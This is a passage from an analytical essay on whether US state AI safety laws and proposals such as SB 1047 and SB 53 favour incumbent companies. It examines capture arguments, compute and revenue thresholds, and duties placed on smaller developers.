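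Companies want the exemption because antitrust law can treat an agreement among rivals to hold back their products as a cartel. Mowshowitz complained in 2023 that the law forbids companies to agree to proceed safely. An exemption would protect incumbents if the agreement slowed every company equally, because the leaders would keep their lead, but if it slowed only the leaders, smaller companies could catch up. By his own standard, the objection that an exemption would protect incumbents deserves the kind of answer he gave to critics of SB 1047.

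He came close to treating the charge as an argument in August, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He conceded that pacing means letting some group of people steer part of the world's future, and that "there are reasons to worry about that". He thought this was a reason to look for the best mechanism. Of the options he discussed, he was most interested in requiring safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. But his concern was who would hold power over AI, and he did not work out what a safety case would cost a smaller company.

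### Motive and effect

Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* discusses Amodei's opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws and says that "skepticism is warranted whenever the head of an incumbent firm calls for more regulation." The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar case for doubting him. Skepticism is a sensible place to start, but it doesn't show that a rule is bad. If Anthropic and a consumer charity proposed the same audit requirement, word for word, a startup would pay the same for the audit under either proposal.

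A company's motive is still evidence about things outsiders can't check. The company knows its own costs and which standards it already meets, and it has a good idea of its rivals' costs. If it wants to hurt competitors, it can choose a definition that looks neutral but isn't. Legislators who know less should therefore look harder at its proposals, especially vague terms and the alternatives it left out.

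Motive should therefore count for less when a proposal is detailed. Anyone could read the thresholds in SB 1047 and calculate who would pay. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter had much less detail, so it was more reasonable to ask what its backers stood to gain. Yet Mowshowitz was most dismissive about motive when discussing the letter, where it mattered more than usual.

Suspicion of an incumbent can also be a reason for stricter rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In a summary for his newsletter, Karpf argued that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also objected to Amodei's comparison of independent monitors with bank regulators,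 on the grounds that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

Mowshowitz doesn't rely on Anthropic's good character either. In December 2026 he wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its interests and sometimes doesn't, and that even the standards it wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate".

### Who wanted SB 1047?

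Supporters of SB 1047 often answered the capture charge by pointing out that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Mowshowitz describes this as mildly positive and stresses that Anthropic never endorsed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was about a year old, said California should probably pass the bill.

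A company that cares only about profit will support a rule if it expects to gain more from weaker competition than it loses through compliance, liability and delay. Opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta suggests that they expected to lose overall. Their opposition is good evidence that they were not behind the bill, but weaker evidence that it would not have helped them against startups, because they could have expected some help and still expected larger losses. Meta also had its open-weight models to protect.

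Anthropic's position has more than one plausible explanation. It already ran many of the tests the bill called for, so it may have expected the bill to hurt it less than its rivals. But the amendments eased the rules for every covered developer. A company that wanted strict rules to hold back rivals would have had little reason to ask for looser ones, unless the original bill was too strict for Anthropic as well.

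Startup investors opposed the bill too. If it had been designed to move business from startups to incumbents, we would expect the incumbents to support it. The shared opposition looks more like an industry resisting a cost, though it doesn't show whether the cost was worth paying.

### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Under this definition, neither a selfish motive nor a benefit to a large company is enough to show capture.

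They interviewed the 17 experts in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The experts came from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models. Most did not think American AI policy had already been captured, though many were concerned about industry's level of influence. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might not agree on when an outcome was against the public interest.

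These results mostly support Mowshowitz, and Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is still going on. But the experts' concern about agenda-setting is awkward for his standard, because agenda-setting affects which problems officials think about before there is a provision to argue over. If large companies persuaded lawmakers to worry about catastrophic risks and ignore market power, a critic could have a good case even if they couldn't point to a provision.

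The AIAL study, led by Abeba Birhane, used news coverage to study influence. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, tested the list on 25 articles and then applied it to 75 more from Reuters. The two most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and violations and contentious readings of existing law. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake.

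Sacks and his allies use these arguments, so the study suggests that a good deal of industry pressure opposes regulation. But an honest opponent of a bad law would use them too. Knowing whom an argument helps doesn't show that it's wrong, and this is true whether the target is Anthropic or Andreessen Horowitz.

Neither study measured what happened to competition after a law took effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg did so for Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018. Within a week, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, largely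 because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising.

The technology industry lobbied to weaken the GDPR, but the law still helped two of the industry's largest companies, much like the drug laws Carpenter describes. The comparison with SB 1047 is loose, because the GDPR applies to companies of every size. But the small suppliers lost business partly because of their customers' choices, and exempting them from the law's duties would not necessarily have prevented that. An AI startup below a compute threshold could lose business in the same way if its customers preferred a supplier that had passed an official audit.

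## Which design choices keep safety rules from protecting incumbents?

A safety rule does less to protect incumbents if small developers don't have to follow it, so the most important choice is which developers it covers. Lawmakers have based this on the amount of computation used in training, the cost of that computation and the developer's revenue. They can also make the duties lighter for a company with few lawyers.

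### Computation, cost or revenue

Mowshowitz endorsed compute thresholds when the 2023 executive order introduced one and wrote that he knew of no viable alternative. A developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use, so it can tell in advance whether the rules will apply, and no official has to judge how capable the model is. However, the rules don't cover a dangerous model trained with computation below the threshold.

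Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, shared Andrew Ng's worry that cheaper computing would bring small companies over a fixed threshold, and both wanted the government to regulate applications of AI instead of model training. Mowshowitz accepted that more companies would cross the threshold. But algorithms improve too, so training with 10²⁶ FLOP will produce a more capable model each year, and he thought the government might have to lower the threshold rather than raise it. He also thought that regulating applications would mean checking what people do with every general-purpose model, which is much more intrusive than monitoring a few large training runs.

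Ng and Mowshowitz can both be right. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computing halves every two years and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. The table starts from Jack Clark's estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024.

| | 2024 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | $70 million | $17.5 million |
| Cost of matching a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024 | $70 million | $1.1 million |
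| Computation that $100 million buys | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The same, in FLOP of 2024 quality | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ |

By 2028 a company spending $17.5 million would cross the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, as Ng feared. If lawmakers still wanted to cover every model as capable as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024, they would have to lower the threshold to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cover companies spending $1.1 million.

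Mowshowitz wanted models that reached the level SB 1047 covered to stay under the rules even after smaller companies could build them, with an exemption for any that could be shown to lack hazardous capabilities. This would only be worth doing if models at that level were dangerous. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), he wrote that he could give reasonable assurance that GPT-4, Claude 3 and the other public models of the time lacked hazardous capabilities, but he thought they were probably below the level the bill covered.

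A training-cost threshold answers Ng's objection because small companies don't come under the rule as computing gets cheaper. The drawback is that more capable models can stay exempt. By 2028, a developer could stay under $100 million with a model equivalent to one trained in 2024 with about 65 times the computation that $100 million bought then (last row of the table). Mowshowitz regretted SB 1047's dollar test for this reason, though he hoped it wouldn't matter much in practice, since the leaders would be spending far more than $100 million and anyone below the threshold would be well behind them.

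Revenue thresholds, which came later, limit the burden on small businesses most directly. If compliance costs $5 million a year, as in the earlier example, and the threshold is $500 million, a covered company spends at most 1% of its revenue on compliance, and the startup with $20 million in revenue spends nothing.

But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A lab that has raised $2 billion from investors and sells nothing is under any revenue threshold, even if it spends over $100 million on computing. Mowshowitz's arguments about SB 1047 predate the change to revenue, but in 2024 he had little sympathy for any company that could spend that much and still call itself "the 'little guy'". *More on SB 53* criticises California's version for counting all of a company's revenue, not just its revenue from AI. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have the full duties at once, even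 though it would be new to AI.

### When a modified model becomes someone else's problem

Many small companies build on a model that another developer trained, so it matters who is responsible for the result. The spring 2024 version of SB 1047 always held the original developer responsible. Mowshowitz gave the example of a company, "Acme", that takes Meta's Llama-3 400B, trains it further with 10²⁷ FLOP and ends up with a GPT-5-level model. Meta, not Acme, would have been responsible for that model. The same rule would have made a small developer that released an open model responsible for whatever a richer company later built on it.

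He proposed that responsibility should pass to the new developer once its further training exceeded 25% of the original computation or 10²⁶ FLOP, whichever was lower. If *C* is the original computation and *D* the further training, it passes when

*D* > min(0.25*C*, 10²⁶).

For a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, responsibility passes from the original developer at a quarter of that compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, because this is lower than 10²⁶. That much compute would have cost about $7 million at Clark's price. A startup that added 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would leave the original developer responsible, but one that added 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for about $14 million, would become responsible itself.

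The startup could become responsible for the model and still have no duties under the spring bill. The model would have used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is below the threshold for a covered model. The startup would have duties only if the model performed as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024, which was the bill's other test.

The 10²⁶ limit matters only when the original model used more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A quarter of Grok-3's 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be 1.15 × 10²⁶, so the lower figure of 10²⁶ would apply.

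The June amendments adopted the 25% rule without that limit, and Mowshowitz was "very happy". They also required developers to give anyone fine-tuning their models enough information to calculate the threshold. The final text replaced the percentage with the fixed amounts described earlier, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million. A company modifying Grok-3 would then have become responsible at about a quarter of the June threshold, which favors the model's original developer over the newcomer building on it.

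Any such rule measures effort, but harm can be serious even when the effort is small. Nick Moran, a critic of the bill, imagined a developer who leaves all chemistry out of a model, which somebody else then fine-tunes on chemical weapons manuals. He compared holding the developer responsible to banning the sale of blank books. Mowshowitz replied that if a small, cheap fine-tune was enough, the developer had made the weapon much easier to build and should be held responsible. That protects the public but burdens small developers of open models, who can't foresee every fine-tune.

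Charles Foster raised a harder case, in which one company releases a safe model, another releases an unsafe one and a third cheaply combines them. The first company has done nothing wrong. In response, Mowshowitz proposed a second amendment that would compare the harm with what people could already do using models known to be safe. Without it, a developer might be blamed because a criminal happened to use its model for payroll or email. The June text also adopted a version of this amendment. It most helps companies behind the leaders, since their models are the most likely to add nothing to what safe models can already do.

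### Duties that a small company can meet

SB 1047 required safety plans but no government approval, so a regulator could not favor companies it already knew by approving them faster. The drawback for safety is that the state may discover a bad plan only after the model is out. When critics said the bill required prior approval, Mowshowitz pointed out that it did not, and he later called the amended version "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

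He isn't opposed to prior review in principle, though. In 2023 he had hoped for a law that would treat capable models as dangerous until proven safe, which is close to licensing. When the programmer John Pressman suggested weighing a model's benefits against its harms, Mowshowitz replied in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that this would have to happen before the project began, perhaps as an optional route for developers. He also defended giving officials some discretion, because a rule that companies can obey to the letter while ignoring its purpose has to be much stricter to achieve the same safety. Discretion gives incumbents a chance to influence how officials apply the rules, and he accepted that some regulatory capture is "always part of the deal".

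The bill's good-faith defence should help a small company that makes an honest mistake. Mowshowitz defended it, but he also listed as a weakness of the bill that the state might find it very hard to win a case. Even with this defence, a company that honestly but wrongly claimed the limited duty exemption had 30 days to report the error and had to stop operating the model until it complied. That would hurt a startup with one product much more than it would hurt Google.

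He noted that SB 1047 could also favour larger companies in lawsuits. Firms often welcome rules that spell out their obligations, because following them may help in court. If courts counted compliance with SB 1047 in a company's favour, covered companies would benefit, but an exempt startup might not.

Mowshowitz also proposed the fee waiver for small businesses, which he thought was "at worst a small mistake". Companies that pay for their own supervision have a reason to keep its cost down, and a waiver weakens that incentive a little. It has almost no effect on safety, but it doesn't help newcomers much either, since fees are a small part of the cost of compliance.

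The bill already provided for published safety protocols, which may help newcomers less than Mowshowitz hoped. A startup can copy a testing plan, but it still needs people to run the tests, and companies may redact the details that would help most. Publication can also hurt small firms. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that published policies could help courts decide what counts as an "industry standard" or "reasonable care". Even if a startup is exempt from the law, a court could then compare its precautions with Google's.

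### What three states enacted

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use several of these ideas. They could do so partly because the US Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to drop the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Mowshowitz called the moratorium "insane" in *AI #123*.

Descriptions of SB 53 often include provisions that California's legislature removed. According to the California State Assembly, amendments dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to change who was covered. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes a version of New York's bill that covered developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment in March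 2026 (dates from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) that replaced that test with a revenue test.

In their final texts, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Transformer names Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of companies above that threshold.

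A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a frontier model, and regularly give the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
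|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing by large developers | None | Every two years, from 2027 | Every year, from 2027 |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |

A smaller frontier developer has far fewer duties than a large one. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a page or so of basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as a large company, and it mustn't mislead people about catastrophic risk. California also bars it from punishing whistleblowers. But the fines in California and New York, up to $1 million for a first violation, apply only to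 large developers, and the Illinois Senate's version had the same limit.

A developer below 10²⁶ FLOP has no obligations under the three laws. Companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them have none either, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. The startup in the earlier example, which added 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, would be exempt from all three even if they counted the combined 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

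New York's law comes closest to licensing. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model there without filing a statement and paying its share of the law's running costs. But the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a company can file it without showing that its model is safe. Illinois has a similar rule. Both states charge only large developers, so smaller ones get the fee waiver that Mowshowitz suggested.

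The Illinois audit is the most expensive addition. At the $500,000 assumed earlier, it would cost a company at the revenue threshold 0.1% of its revenue. A company that crosses the threshold has 90 days to hire an auditor. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws, and each new state could add another set of fixed costs. So far the shared definitions limit the problem, and a smaller frontier developer must deal with three agencies only if something goes badly wrong.

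These laws could still expand. New York's new office may consider further reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, so expansion is slower there.

### Small companies with dangerous models

The revenue threshold is a good answer to the charge as far as direct costs are concerned. The full duties fall on companies that can easily pay for them, which gives competitors with less revenue an advantage. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as creating "a level playing field", because labs might otherwise cut back on safety disclosures to compete. That applies among the large companies, but a smaller rival can still legally disclose less.

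The exemption doesn't quite fit its stated purpose. In AGORA's text, California's legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but the exemption depends only on a company's size, not on whether it is behind. The lab with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train the most capable model in the world and owe only the page of basic facts, incident reports and honesty about risk, and the law would not fine it for failing to meet even those duties. New York's original test would have covered the lab once it had spent $100 million on computing for frontier models. A law could close this gap by applying the full duties to any frontier developer that met either the revenue or the spending test.

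That would still miss a small company whose efficient methods keep it below 10²⁶ FLOP. California's legislature wrote that models from smaller companies may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that new legislation may then be needed. Mowshowitz defended SB 1047's performance clause by arguing that using less computation doesn't change what a model can do, which suggests he would want such a company covered. The limited duty exemption, his preferred way to spare newcomers, depended on a model's capabilities. That fits the danger better than a revenue test does, but it requires someone to measure those capabilities.
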